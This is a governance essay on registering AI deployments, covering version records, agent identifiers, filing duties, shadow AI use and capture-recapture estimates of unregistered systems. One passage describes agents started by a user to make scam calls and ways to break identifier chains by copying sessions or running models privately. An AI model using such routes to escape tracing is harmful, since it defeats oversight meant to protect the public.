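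A good way to fill in the underlying-model field is to link to the provider's component list, so that the deployer doesn't have to copy it. The list cannot replace the deployment record, though, because 400 hospitals with the same product would all have the same list. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes a broader list that includes information about deployment and operation. Even the basic lists may be hard to produce. Pepe, D'Amici and Izzo (2026) write in *AIGen* that tools for generating them automatically in the standard format remain scarce.

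If a product uses several models, the provider should give a version number to each combination it releases, as well as to each model. Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, point out that a service such as ChatGPT combines multiple models with input and output filters. Suppose a triage tool uses one model to transcribe speech, another to summarise symptoms and a third to score the risk. If each model has had four versions, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations, and a fault may appear in only one of them.

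### Identifiers for AI systems and agents

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an identifier for each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. Like the medical code, it has one part shared by every instance of a system and another unique to the instance. The identifier would come with a description of the system, its incident history and links to related instances.

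Each instance of a system needs its own identifier because the same system can behave differently in two sessions. In one session, a user may give it harmful instructions or an attacker may hijack it. The access codes that websites issue to software do not work as instance identifiers because they usually identify a user or device and differ between websites.

The links matter most when agents start other agents. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it starts several more agents, possibly through different AI companies. Each new agent's identifier links to the original. The telephone company stores the identifiers with its call records, and the police follow the links back to the user.

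The researchers admit that the police might manage this without identifiers, by tracing network addresses, and that the main benefit of identifiers might be speed. A scammer could break the chain by copying text from one session into a new one, or by running the agents on a private computer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that criminals could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. An investigator should therefore treat an identifier as a lead and look for other evidence before accusing anyone.

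Neither half of Chan and colleagues' identifier specifies the deployment. If a bank uses one system to answer customers and to check loan applications, the first half is the same for both uses, and the second half changes with every conversation. Tracing needs a middle part that identifies the organisation and its purpose:

system and version – deployment – instance

The register would hold one record for each deployment, and the logs would hold each agent's instance number. A register with an entry for every agent would soon become unmanageable, since a single test can involve more than a thousand agents, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. When an agent starts another at a different company, both companies' logs should include the identifier of the deployment where the chain began.

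### Which changes need a new record?

Reuel and colleagues point out that AI companies frequently replace the models they host without notice. Documentation can also lag behind. Chan and colleagues found that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the document describing the system since its first release.

One proposal is that a system should get a new identifier when its underlying model changes or when someone *fine-tunes* it (trains it further on extra data), and that the new identifier should link to the old one. That works well for identifying systems. But if every update also created a new deployment record, a hospital that had used one tool for eight years might have dozens of records, and anyone counting them would greatly overestimate the number of deployments.

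A deployment is defined by its deployer, product and purpose, so a register needs a new record when any of these changes. If all three stay the same, the existing record needs a new dated version whenever a change could alter the system's output for the same input.

| Change | What to file |
|---|---|
| An employer starts using its hiring tool to choose staff for redundancy | New record |
| A clinic switches to a competitor's triage tool | New record; mark the old one as retired |
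| Another company takes over the clinic | New record, linked to the old one |
| The provider replaces the model inside the product | New version in the same record |
| The deployer fine-tunes the system on its own data | New version, linked to the original |
| Someone changes the instructions, safety filters, connected tools or the score at which the system raises an alert | New version in the same record |
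| The provider redesigns the screen without affecting the output | Nothing |

Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging a similar set of changes, including fine-tuning and changes to safety filters or to the tools a system can use. Some changes will still be hard to classify. For example, a redesigned screen that hides a warning doesn't alter the system's output, but staff may act on that output differently, so the provider should record the redesign too.

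Recording the software version would be a burden if 400 deployers had to edit their records after every update. For hosted software, the provider could publish one dated version history, and each deployment record could link to it or state that the deployer has stayed on a particular version. If the provider updates some customers before others, it would have to list who received the update and when.

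McKernon and colleagues propose a check twice a year. That may be often enough for a contact address, but a faulty version could be released and replaced within six weeks. A system that learns continuously has no natural versions, but its provider could save a dated copy every day or week and treat each copy as a version. Investigators could then at least test a copy from close to the date of the incident.

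### Checking that an entry is true

Reuel and colleagues ask what a register that tracks changing AI systems should store and how anyone could verify its contents. The second question is harder to answer, because a provider can enter "version 4.1" whatever software it is running.

If a deployer such as a hospital has the model on its own computers, an inspector can easily check the file by calculating its hash and comparing it with the one the provider published. A match proves that the hospital has the right file, but not that the tool was using it on the day a patient was harmed. This check isn't possible if the model runs on the provider's computers, because the hospital has no file to check.

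Reuel and colleagues describe a stronger method for hosted systems. The provider runs the system in a protected part of a computer chip, and an auditor tests it there. The chip then issues a certificate for exactly that software, and the certificate goes into a public register. Users can later request a certificate with each answer, and it will match the public one only if the software hasn't changed. But the protection requires a lot of extra computing, which would in effect limit the method to a few critical systems. Providers may also update a system more often than auditors can test it. A zero-knowledge proof would instead let a provider prove which model it had used without revealing the model, but in 2024 this technique was too slow for the largest models.

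For most deployments, it is more practical to compare records kept by different organisations. If the provider's log shows an update on 15 March and the hospital's log shows the new version from the same day, the register's entry is probably right. An inspector could do this for a random sample. If 5 of 50 records had the wrong version, the best estimate would be that 10% of the register's version entries were wrong, although with so small a sample the true figure could also be 5% or 20%. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a form that reveals tampering, which would make the comparison more reliable.

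A deployer can look for silent updates by running the same hundred old cases through the system every week. A sudden shift in the answers would suggest that something had changed, but it wouldn't show what. Some systems' answers vary by chance, so the deployer would first need to know how much variation is normal.

Technical checks do not work for every field. A hash cannot show whether an employer used a ranking tool for hiring or for redundancies. An inspector would have to interview staff and look at the decisions they made.

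### Tracing 400 licences

Suppose a provider sells 400 licences for a triage tool through two resellers. Each licence covers one clinic's use for one purpose. The tool is in use at 260 clinics, and the other 140 have never switched it on.

A patient complains that one of the clinics sent her home on 12 March with appendicitis. The investigator searches the register for the clinic and finds two deployments in use on that date, a chatbot for booking appointments and the triage tool. The purpose field shows that the triage tool is the one to examine, and its record names the provider and the reseller.

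The clinic's version history shows that it received version 4.2 on 15 March, two weeks after the provider released it, because the reseller tests updates before installing them. The patient's score therefore came from version 4.1, not 4.2 as the investigator might assume from the release date. The clinic's log confirms this, and the component list for 4.1 identifies the model that summarised her symptoms. Engineers rerun the case and find that the summary left out her abdominal pain.

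The provider now wants to warn every clinic that ever used version 4.1, so they can review earlier patients. Clinics can skip updates, so the provider cannot assume they all ran version 4.1. Suppose all 260 did, but the provider's records are incomplete. It knows the reseller for 90% of the deployments, the deployer for 80% of those, and the version history for 70% of the deployments where it knows both.

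| Step | Share known | Deployments remaining |
|---|---|---|
| In use | | 260 |
| Reseller known | 90% | 234 |
| Deployer known | 80% of those | 187 |
| Version known | 70% of those | 131 |

The provider can reach 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 of the clinics, or about 131 of the 260. Each step looks fairly good by itself, but the losses combine to put about half the deployments out of reach.

Complete version histories would raise the number to 187, compared with 164 if the provider knew every deployer and 146 if it knew every reseller. The provider could also reach 187 clinics immediately by warning every clinic it can identify, whatever version it used. If only half of them had run version 4.1, about 94 of those warnings would probably be unnecessary. That is acceptable when patients are in danger, but clinics that receive many irrelevant warnings may stop reading them.

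The other 73 clinics are harder to reach. The provider knows the reseller for 47 of them and can ask it to pass on the warning. The provider has no information for tracing the remaining 26 and might have to make a public announcement.

Suppose 118 clinics confirm that they have reviewed their patients. That is 90% of the 131 that received the first warning, 45% of the 260 that used the tool, and 30% of the 400 that bought it. The share of affected clinics that have acted is 45%, though the provider might prefer to publish the 90%. A regulator could calculate the 45% only if the records showed which clinics had switched the tool on.

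## Who should file the record, and what would make them do it?

No single organisation in the triage example could fill in all twelve fields. The provider has the version numbers, the resellers know which clinics they sold to, and only a clinic can say what it uses the tool for. If the law required one of them to file the whole record, much of it would be blank or guesswork.

| Party | Usually knows | Often does not know |
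|---|---|---|
| Provider | Customer accounts, versions, update dates, and volume if it hosts the system | The customer's purpose, the people affected, who bought through a reseller |
| Cloud host (a company that rents out computers) | Which account is paying, and how much computing it uses | The purpose, and sometimes which model is running |
| Reseller | Which customer has which product, and when it passed on updates | Whether staff rely on the output |
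| Deployer | Purpose, people affected, place, dates of use | The underlying model, and updates the provider did not announce |
| Public buyer | Contract, supplier, permitted uses | What each office does under a broad agreement |

AI developers publish little about how customers use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main model. They averaged 25% for usage data and 29% for impact, which covers the products and customers that depend on the model. No company gave detailed figures for the amount of use. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, said deployers do not tell them how heavily they use the models or for what. Both still scored at least 80% on usage data, perhaps partly because the index can credit a company that admits a gap and names whoever holds the information.

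The other companies may know more than they publish, but probably not everything a register needs. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even companies that control access to their models have a narrow view of what customers do with them. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, a Chinese model developer.

### Splitting the duty

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that responsibilities follow each party's actual control over a system and its access to information. Applied to a deployment record, that principle suggests the following procedure:

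1. The provider opens an entry when a customer switches the system on. It gives the customer's name, the product and any outside model, and links the entry to its version history.
2. If a reseller made the sale, the reseller gives the customer's name directly to the register, so that it does not have to show its customer list to the provider.
3. The deployer has 30 days to confirm the entry and add the purpose, the people affected, the place and a contact. If a bank uses the system for two purposes, it splits the entry in two.
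4. A public buyer checks its contracts against the register before paying.

Each party is responsible for its own fields. If a clinic ignores the request, its entry stays in the register as unconfirmed, and an authority can still send the clinic a warning. An organisation that builds its own system has to do every step itself.

The EU's procedure for public bodies already follows a similar order. The provider registers the product, and the council then links its own use to that registration. The provider would now also open an entry for each customer. At least some providers could do this, because a court has already ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled its AI features. It is also better to open the entry when the customer switches the product on than when it buys it. In the triage example, this would produce 260 entries instead of 400.

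### Downloaded models

The developer of an open model cannot file entries for its users, because it does not know who they are. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts total downloads of the leading open language models at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. This total counts requests to Hugging Face, so an automated test that fetches a model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and copies it to 500 branches may add one.

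Someone else can often open the entry. A software firm that builds a product on an open model and sells it is the provider, and can register its customers in the usual way. A cloud host that offers the model as a ready-made service can do the same. The largest open models need so much computing power that many organisations will probably rent it. But about three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many of those can run on a good office computer.

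An organisation that downloads a model and runs it privately would have to file the whole record itself, and the developer could not tell whether it had. The World Internet Conference suggests keeping records of downstream use and redistribution, but only the people copying the model could supply those records if anyone can copy the file. Hugging Face does let people who upload a modified model tag it with the model it was made from. Lambert and Brand used these tags to count modified versions, and a developer could use them to warn the people who made those versions, though not the people who use the versions.

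A hospital's best reason to register a downloaded model may be that it would then receive warnings. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix for an open model works only if its users choose to install it.

### AI switched on in existing software

Hospitals get much of their AI from companies they already deal with. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology office, found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of falling ill again, in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. In the same survey, 80% used tools from the supplier of their patient-record software, according to *Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance*. That share must be of the hospitals with predictive AI, which makes it about 57% of all hospitals. A few record-software companies could therefore open entries for most of the hospitals that use predictive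 AI.

The provider should open these entries because AI can appear in a customer's software without the customer deciding to add it. ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, describes AI assistants appearing in software that a company had licensed years earlier, with no new purchase. Microsoft (2026) told customers in January that Copilot would be on by default in its employee-survey software, Viva Glint, from March. Another Microsoft notice, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, gave administrators until 24 July 2026 to act before models run by OpenAI switched on automatically in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft knew the date, but an administrator who missed the notice would have had no reason to update a record.

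One product can also run on several companies' models. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses an OpenAI model by default but also offers Anthropic's Claude, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The entry should list both models, and the deployer would have to log which one produced each summary.

The provider should mark the entry "available" and change it to "in use" after the first real output. But an entry for every writing aid would make the important ones hard to find. A company could instead declare general office use of an assistant once, as US agencies do, and file a separate record if it also used that assistant to rank job applicants. Only the company, as the deployer, would know about that second use.

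### Staff with personal accounts

Neither the provider nor the employer can easily register AI that staff use through private accounts. A survey that began in November 2024 questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Of the more than 32,000 workers surveyed, 58% intentionally used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports from the same survey that free public tools were more common than tools from employers (70% against 42%), that 44% admitted breaking their employer's rules on AI, and that 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

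More recent surveys also find that the practice is common. *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that 76% of 1,020 employees surveyed in May 2026 had used AI tools they found themselves. It also quotes an executive at Okta, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, who said that 52% of workers use unapproved AI. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month.

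These figures do not measure the same thing. A worker whose employer has no AI policy can use a personal tool without breaking any rule, and 41% of the employees in the May survey said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance. The surveys also do not show how many people use a private account to make decisions about someone else. It is much more important to register a manager's use of a chatbot to choose which of two employees to dismiss than an employee's use of one to polish an email.

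To find these users, providers would have to read private conversations for clues about people's jobs. Employers would do better to give staff an approved tool, because the provider can then open an entry for the employer's account. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded secret source code to a public chatbot, but the Okta executive thinks bans lead employees to hide their use more. His company sells an alternative to bans, so he has an interest in saying this, but the high rate of concealment in the Melbourne survey makes his claim plausible.

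Employers could also require staff to write the tool's name and the date in the case file whenever AI contributes to a decision about a person. An investigator could then trace that decision even if the deployment was not in the register. Some employees would still hide their use of AI, so employers should also promise not to punish those who admit it.

### Short-lived agents

An agent may exist for only six minutes, less time than a person might need to fill in a form. Suppose a travel company's agent is rebooking passengers after a storm and starts a second agent, run by another AI company, to translate messages to hotels. The travel company should already have a deployment record for rebooking. If both AI companies included that record's number in their logs, nobody would need to file a new record for the translation agent.

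This works only if the first agent has a record, and employees can set up agents without telling the people who would file one. TechTarget cites a February 2026 poll of 500 American executives by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young, in which 52% of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight. A platform for building agents could file a record as soon as an employee scheduled an agent to run regularly or let it send messages and make payments. It could also refuse those permissions until the agent had a deployment number.

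Few governments are ready to enforce such a rule. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that only about a third had fairly stable arrangements for agents' permissions, responsibility and traceability. The rule would be even harder to enforce for an agent built on a downloaded model, because no platform or provider could open the entry or withhold permission.

### What would make them file?

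| Incentive | Evidence from other fields | Evidence for AI deployment records |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Weak when regulators rarely impose them | None |
| Public naming | Mixed | Mixed, from a related transparency index |
| Automatic filing | Good for dates and identities, but software errors can go unnoticed | Workday's court-ordered list suggests it is feasible |
| Protection for prompt reporters | Long use in aviation | None |
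| No benefit without an entry | Strong for medical journals and vehicle registration | Britain uses a mild version, with no published measure of its effect |

Whether a fine makes a company file depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose filing takes staff time worth $150, the fine for not filing is $10,000, and the regulator catches 1% of unregistered deployments. The expected fine is 0.01 × $10,000 = $100, so a company that cared only about money would not file. If the regulator caught 5%, the expected fine would be $500 and filing would be cheaper. The FDA has never fined anyone for missing trial results, and Honda's penalty came after about eleven years of missing claims.

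Public naming has had some effect on AI companies, but it may not last. In the 2024 edition of the transparency index, 14 developers submitted reports and disclosed new information on an average of more than 16 of the 100 questions. The next year only seven submitted reports, and the average score fell from 58 to about 41. The scores are not directly comparable because the researchers had replaced 55 questions and made some others stricter. The drop in participation is clearer evidence that companies can tire of a voluntary ranking. Naming would probably work even less well on small deployers, since few people would notice a dental clinic's low ranking.

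Automatic filing relies less on people's memory and goodwill. A provider's software can report when a customer switched on a feature or received a new version, but not that the customer uses the feature to choose tenants. Automatic reports would also need checking, as Honda's coding mistake showed.

Protection from penalties is most useful for companies that discover they have forgotten to file. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days to a confidential system that NASA runs. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, though some pilots would presumably report without it. A register's rules could waive the fine for a late entry if the company filed it before an investigator asked.

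Blocking a benefit has the best record, mainly because the filer has to act before getting something it wants. The journals' 2005 rule worked in this way, as does the requirement to register a car before driving it. From 2005 to 2018, Medicare also paid for many implanted defibrillators only if hospitals sent data on the patients to a national registry. For AI, there are at least four benefits to block:

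- **Payment.** A public body's accounts department could reject an invoice that has no deployment number. This would be easy to enforce but would not cover free tools or private companies.
- **Reimbursement.** A health insurer could refuse to pay for a scan that AI had read unless the claim included the number. It would have no effect on AI that hospitals do not bill for, such as staff scheduling.
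- **Liability insurance.** Insurers could exclude harm from unregistered systems. Nobody seems to have tested this, and some deployers would discover the exclusion only after an accident.
- **Model access.** A provider could withhold full access until the customer had confirmed its entry. This would reach private companies as well, but some customers might switch to an open model.

Of the four, payment by public bodies is the easiest to try because the buyer can act without a new law. Blocking model access would have the widest reach but could also do the most harm. The block should apply only to new deployments, so that a hospital doesn't lose its triage tool overnight because an administrator missed an email.

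None of these conditions ensures that an entry is accurate. A company that needs a registration number quickly can write "business improvement" in the purpose field, and the buyer has less power over the company after paying it.

### Renewal and closure

Entries also go out of date. Suppose a register starts with 1,000 deployments, 10% of those still in use stop each year, and nobody closes the entries. After five years, about 590 are still in use (1,000 × 0.9⁵). If the provider then fixed a fault in all of them, the register would show a completion rate of only 59%. If entries had to be renewed each year, at most about one in ten would be for a system no longer in use.

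The deployer should confirm the system's purpose, contact and status once a year, or every six months if the system affects people's health, jobs or legal rights. Between confirmations, the provider's software would update the versions listed in the record. The deployer should also report any new purpose within a fixed period, such as the 30 days that OMB gives US agencies to report waiving a safeguard.

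An expired entry should stay in the register. The entry may have expired because the clinic stopped using the tool or because its manager left, and in the second case the clinic still needs warnings. The register's operator should mark the entry "not confirmed since March 2027", keep sending warnings, and ask the provider whether the clinic's account is active.

To close an entry, the deployer should give the last day of use and say who will keep the logs. The provider should then confirm that access has ended. TechTarget warns that even after a feature is switched off, some data may still go to an outside model, and a later update could reverse the setting. If the provider's system records new activity after the closing date, the register should reopen the entry and notify the deployer. If the deployer has gone out of business, the provider can close the entry alone. The register should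 keep the old record and its number in all cases.

### Objections to the split duty

To open an entry, a provider needs only the account, the version, the dates and a count of outputs. The deployer can send its purpose straight to the register, which can also forward warnings, so the provider never has to see that purpose. These limits matter because customers may object to a system that makes providers monitor them. Providers can already learn a lot from what people type. Wan and colleagues praise Anthropic for publishing findings from a million consumer conversations, but a law firm might reasonably not want its provider to study its conversations for a government register.

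That answer does not remove the worry about the government, because a newspaper or a political group may not want officials to know which AI it uses, even if its provider already knows. Limiting the register to uses with serious effects on people would leave out most of what such organisations do with AI, but their hiring software would still be covered.

A complicated form could discourage small deployers. Independent American hospitals already use predictive AI less than those that belong to a larger system (37% compared with 86% in 2024). Many employers may also not know that a duty exists. Human Resources Director reports that 57% of HR professionals in American states with laws on AI in employment were unaware of those laws. If the provider fills in the technical fields and puts the remaining questions in its set-up screen, a clinic can answer them without a compliance department or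 any knowledge of the law. Downloaded models may have no set-up screen, so a small organisation using one would still need help from the register's staff.

The most difficult objection is that filers will opt out or mislabel what they do. One company declined to take part in the transparency index because it did not consider itself an AI developer, and some US agencies have relabelled uses so that stricter rules no longer apply. A duty to file leaves less room for this if it depends on facts, such as whether software produces a score about a person, rather than on how a company sees itself. Having both the provider and the customer file also makes some false labels easier to spot. If a provider sells a product for ranking job applicants and the customer registers it as "office administration", the register's staff can ask why.

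Comparing the vendor's filing with the employer's won't expose a false label that both prefer. A vendor might call its product a "talent insights dashboard" to avoid the rules on hiring tools, and an employer that wants to avoid the same rules would have good reason to agree.

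## How can unregistered deployments be found and counted?

If a vendor and an employer both give an AI system the same false label, an investigator needs a record made for another purpose to catch it, such as a contract or a job applicant's complaint.

Measuring the register's coverage also takes outside evidence, because a register with 120 entries looks the same whether 130 deployments exist or 1,300. Britain's Government Digital Service faced this problem when it checked its records against departments' own lists of tools. An auditor has to find deployments without using the register, then check how many of them are in it.

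Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, collected 8,368 records from national registers and international collections covering 72 countries. Where a national and an international source covered the same country, their records overlapped only partly. Different inclusion rules probably explain some of the difference, but it would not be safe to treat either source as complete.

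### Contracts and insurance claims

A search for unregistered deployments can start with spending records, because many governments publish their contracts. *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, used American contract data to study which AI and cloud companies the government buys from. Contracts are better evidence of what agencies buy than of what they use. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government* found many small contracts, mostly for research rather than hardware or software, and some of those projects may never have reached daily use.

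A contract search also misses AI that an agency received as a gift. Lipton (2026) reports in *“Free” Surveillance Tech Still Comes At A High And Dangerous Cost* that American police have long received "free" surveillance equipment from vendors, federal agencies and wealthy donors. These gifts bypass local oversight, so an auditor may most want to find the police forces that receive them.

Insurance claims are better evidence of use. American doctors bill insurers with a standard code for each procedure, and a few codes are only for procedures that use AI. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for these codes. By then the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices, but the study found only 16 AI procedures with their own codes. Fourteen of the 16 appeared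 in at least one claim, and only four in more than 1,000.

Two procedures accounted for 82,403 of the 91,510 claims, or 90%. One estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries from a scan, and the other checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Use was more common in richer areas, urban areas and areas with a teaching hospital.

In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a different database of privately insured patients, though their data also stop in 2023. They counted 335 uses of AI software in 2018 and 6,939 in 2023, about a twentyfold increase. Over the six years, doctors used it on 8,272 of about 16 million patients, or roughly one in 1,900. The heart scan analysis made up 75% of all uses, so use had not become much less concentrated as it grew.

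Neither study shows that the hundreds of other authorised devices sat unused. Radiologists usually bill for a scan under the same code whether or not AI helped read it, so Wu and colleagues could not count most radiology AI. Zhang and colleagues add that claims may miss software built into a machine or into a hospital's patient-record system, where much of hospitals' predictive AI runs. An auditor could use claims to check the register's entries for heart scan software, but not those for tools that predict which patients will fall ill again.

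### Surveys and records requests

The Netherlands Court of Audit found unregistered systems by asking government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 systems, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the national algorithm register.

Officials may have registered more than 5% of the systems they should have, because 167 of the 433 systems were experiments, which might not have belonged in the register yet. If all 22 registered systems were among the other 266, about 8% of those were registered, which is still very low. A presentation by the Algemene Rekenkamer (2024) (the court's Dutch name) acknowledges that the organisations supplied the information themselves, so an official who forgot a system when filling in the register could easily forget it again when answering the survey. The survey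 also excluded military and national security systems.

Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders demand documents that an organisation would not volunteer, but it can release only what it has. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a paper on how vendors describe AI they sell to governments, argues that public agencies often have little insight into the systems they buy, and refers to an analysis of open-records requests to 42 American public bodies. A request might therefore show that a council uses a product without revealing the product's version or underlying model.

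### Lists kept by outside groups

Campaigners have used such sources to build their own registers. In February 2023 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, launched a list of 41 automated tools that public bodies used in areas such as policing, benefits and immigration. Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) says that the government had explained only six tools in current use under its own transparency standard. The official records therefore covered at most 15% of the charity's list. Filing was still voluntary, so public bodies broke no rule by not filing. By October the charity had found 55 tools.

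The Atlas of Surveillance is much larger. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, uses it to map which police forces have which surveillance technologies. According to EFF, it had more than 15,000 data points from over 6,000 places by August 2026. Some of these are for drones and body-worn cameras, which do not necessarily use AI.

EFF's *Methodology* reports that volunteers do most of the searching. Each volunteer receives one place and one technology, such as body-worn cameras in Tulsa, and spends 20 to 30 minutes looking for news stories, press releases and meeting minutes. Many of the assignments come from a commercial database of government purchases. Interns and staff then check each entry. The group has also filed hundreds of freedom-of-information requests, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric surveillance database reaches 10,000 data points*.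 The Atlas can omit current deployments. It can also include retired ones because, EFF warns, a police force may have dropped a technology without any reporter noticing.

Outsiders can measure coverage precisely if they have a complete list of who must report. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* checks the websites of 126 Australian agencies daily for required statements about AI. It lists 112 agencies with a statement, 11 exempt and three yet to publish, so 97% of the agencies required to publish one have done so. It can identify the other three, as the TrialsTracker identifies sponsors with overdue results. But one agency's statement may cover any number of deployments, and no official list shows how many there should be.

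Another method, which needs no cooperation from the government, is to check its public documents for AI-written text. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged almost nothing from 2021. For 2026, the average share of text flagged was 7% for the Chinese sources and 5% for the American ones, although only four of the ten sources had a statistically significant signal.

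*Military Review*, a journal published by the US Army's university press, had one of the higher American scores, at 10%. The Department of Defense does not file in the federal AI inventory, so this is evidence of use that the inventory would not show. The evidence is weak, because an officer may have drafted an essay at home on a private account, and the program can be wrong. Pangram also helped fund the research. An auditor could use such a result to decide where to ask questions, but not to add a deployment to the count.

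### Estimating what both lists missed

Suppose an auditor has a register with 120 deployments and a procurement search that found 90, of which 45 are also in the register. Together the two lists contain 120 + 90 − 45 = 165 different deployments. There are probably some deployments that neither list includes.

*Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate how many unregistered deployments there are. The Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it in the 1890s to count plaice in a fjord. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

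The procurement search works like the second catch. Half of the deployments it found (45 of 90) are in the register, so the register probably contains about half of all deployments:

Estimated total = (number in list A × number in list B) / number in both = 120 × 90 / 45 = 240

Coverage = 120 / 240 = 50%

About 75 deployments would then be missing from both lists. Chance also affects how much the lists overlap. A standard formula that appears in Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, gives a plausible range of about 200 to 276 for the total, which puts coverage between 43% and 60%.

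The method's estimate matched an actual count of deaths from accidents at work in Norway. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) covers deaths from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 and the national death register 141, with 98 in both, so the method estimates 171 × 141 / 98 = 246 deaths. The researchers combined four separate registers and also found 246. The inspectorate had missed 30% of them, even though employers were legally required to report them.

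The perfect match was partly luck. Pairing the inspectorate's list with a list of compensation claims gave an estimate of 265, and all four registers may have missed a few deaths. Still, both estimates were far closer to the truth than the inspectorate's count of 171.

### When one list depends on the other

The formula assumes that the lists are *independent*, meaning that a deployment in one list is no more or less likely than any other to be in the second. AI deployments will often violate this assumption. A large hospital with a compliance department is more likely to register its systems and to buy them through published contracts, while a small clinic may do neither.

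In this example, the lists are independent within each group but not overall:

| | Large organisations | Small organisations | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of deployments | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| In the register | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Found in contracts | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| In both | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| Estimate from the formula | 100 | 500 | 240 |

The auditor sees the same three numbers as before (120, 90 and 45), estimates 240 deployments and reports coverage of 50%. There are actually 600 deployments, and coverage is 20%. The error comes from what statisticians call *positive dependence*, which makes the estimate too low and the register look more complete than it is. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) describes this bias as common in human rights research. A sensible auditor would report 240 as a probable minimum.

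The auditor could get the right answer here by treating large and small organisations separately, as the last row shows. That works only if the auditor knows which differences matter. Dependence between the sources can also make the estimate too high. If a register mostly contains systems that agencies built themselves, for example, a search of contracts will seldom find the same ones.

Comparing two lists to estimate how many deployments are missing from both is least reliable when one list feeds the other. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examines this problem in counts of people with drug problems in England, where the police and probation services refer people to treatment. People who are on the treatment list because of a referral don't help a statistician estimate how many people are on no list. An AI register would have the same problem if public bodies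 refused to pay invoices without a deployment number. Every paid deployment would be in the register, so an auditor who checked it against payment records would find 100% coverage, however many free or home-built systems were missing. The payment rule would still be worth having, but the auditor would need a second source other than payments.

Adding sources can help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three, because two lists alone can't show whether they depend on each other. The sources also have to be separate, which the Atlas of Surveillance and a search of police contracts would not be, since many of the Atlas's leads come from purchase records.

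Even three lists may not be enough for a reliable total. Jones and colleagues had three lists that together contained 192,551 different drug users, and they tried several statistical models of how the lists might be related. Four models fitted the data perfectly, so the data could not show which was right, and their estimates of the total number of drug users ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Experts rejected the highest estimate because it conflicted with other evidence, such as the number of drug-related deaths. An auditor of AI deployments would also need to know how each list was made, and should publish a range when more than one model is plausible.

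### Missed matches and retired systems

The auditor also has to recognise the same deployment in both lists. The register might list a hospital and its triage tool, while the contract lists the hospital group and a reseller. If the auditor misses five of the 45 matches, the estimate rises to 120 × 90 / 40 = 270 and estimated coverage falls from 50% to 44%. If the auditor misses ten, the estimate is 309 and estimated coverage is 39%. Five false matches would instead lower the estimate to 216 and raise estimated coverage to 56%.

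A few matching errors change the estimate much more when the overlap between lists is small. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* (Vuillermoz, Aouba and colleagues, 2014) compared official death certificates that mentioned homelessness with a campaign group's list of homeless people who had died. The researchers could use only 754 of the group's 1,145 records, and they found 27 of those people among the 241 death certificates. They estimated 754 × 241 / 27 = 6,730 deaths, with a plausible range from 4,381 to 9,079. The certificates had no names, so the researchers had to match people by details such as age, sex and date of death. Five more matches would have cut the estimate to about 5,700.

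The Norwegian researchers could match records more easily because every resident has an 11-digit number that all four registers used. A permanent deployment number would help an auditor in the same way if it also appeared on contracts and in logs. Until then, the auditor could publish a second estimate that allows for missed matches. *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age*, a study from Sierra Leone, did this because names and ages varied so much between its records, but its correction was arbitrary.

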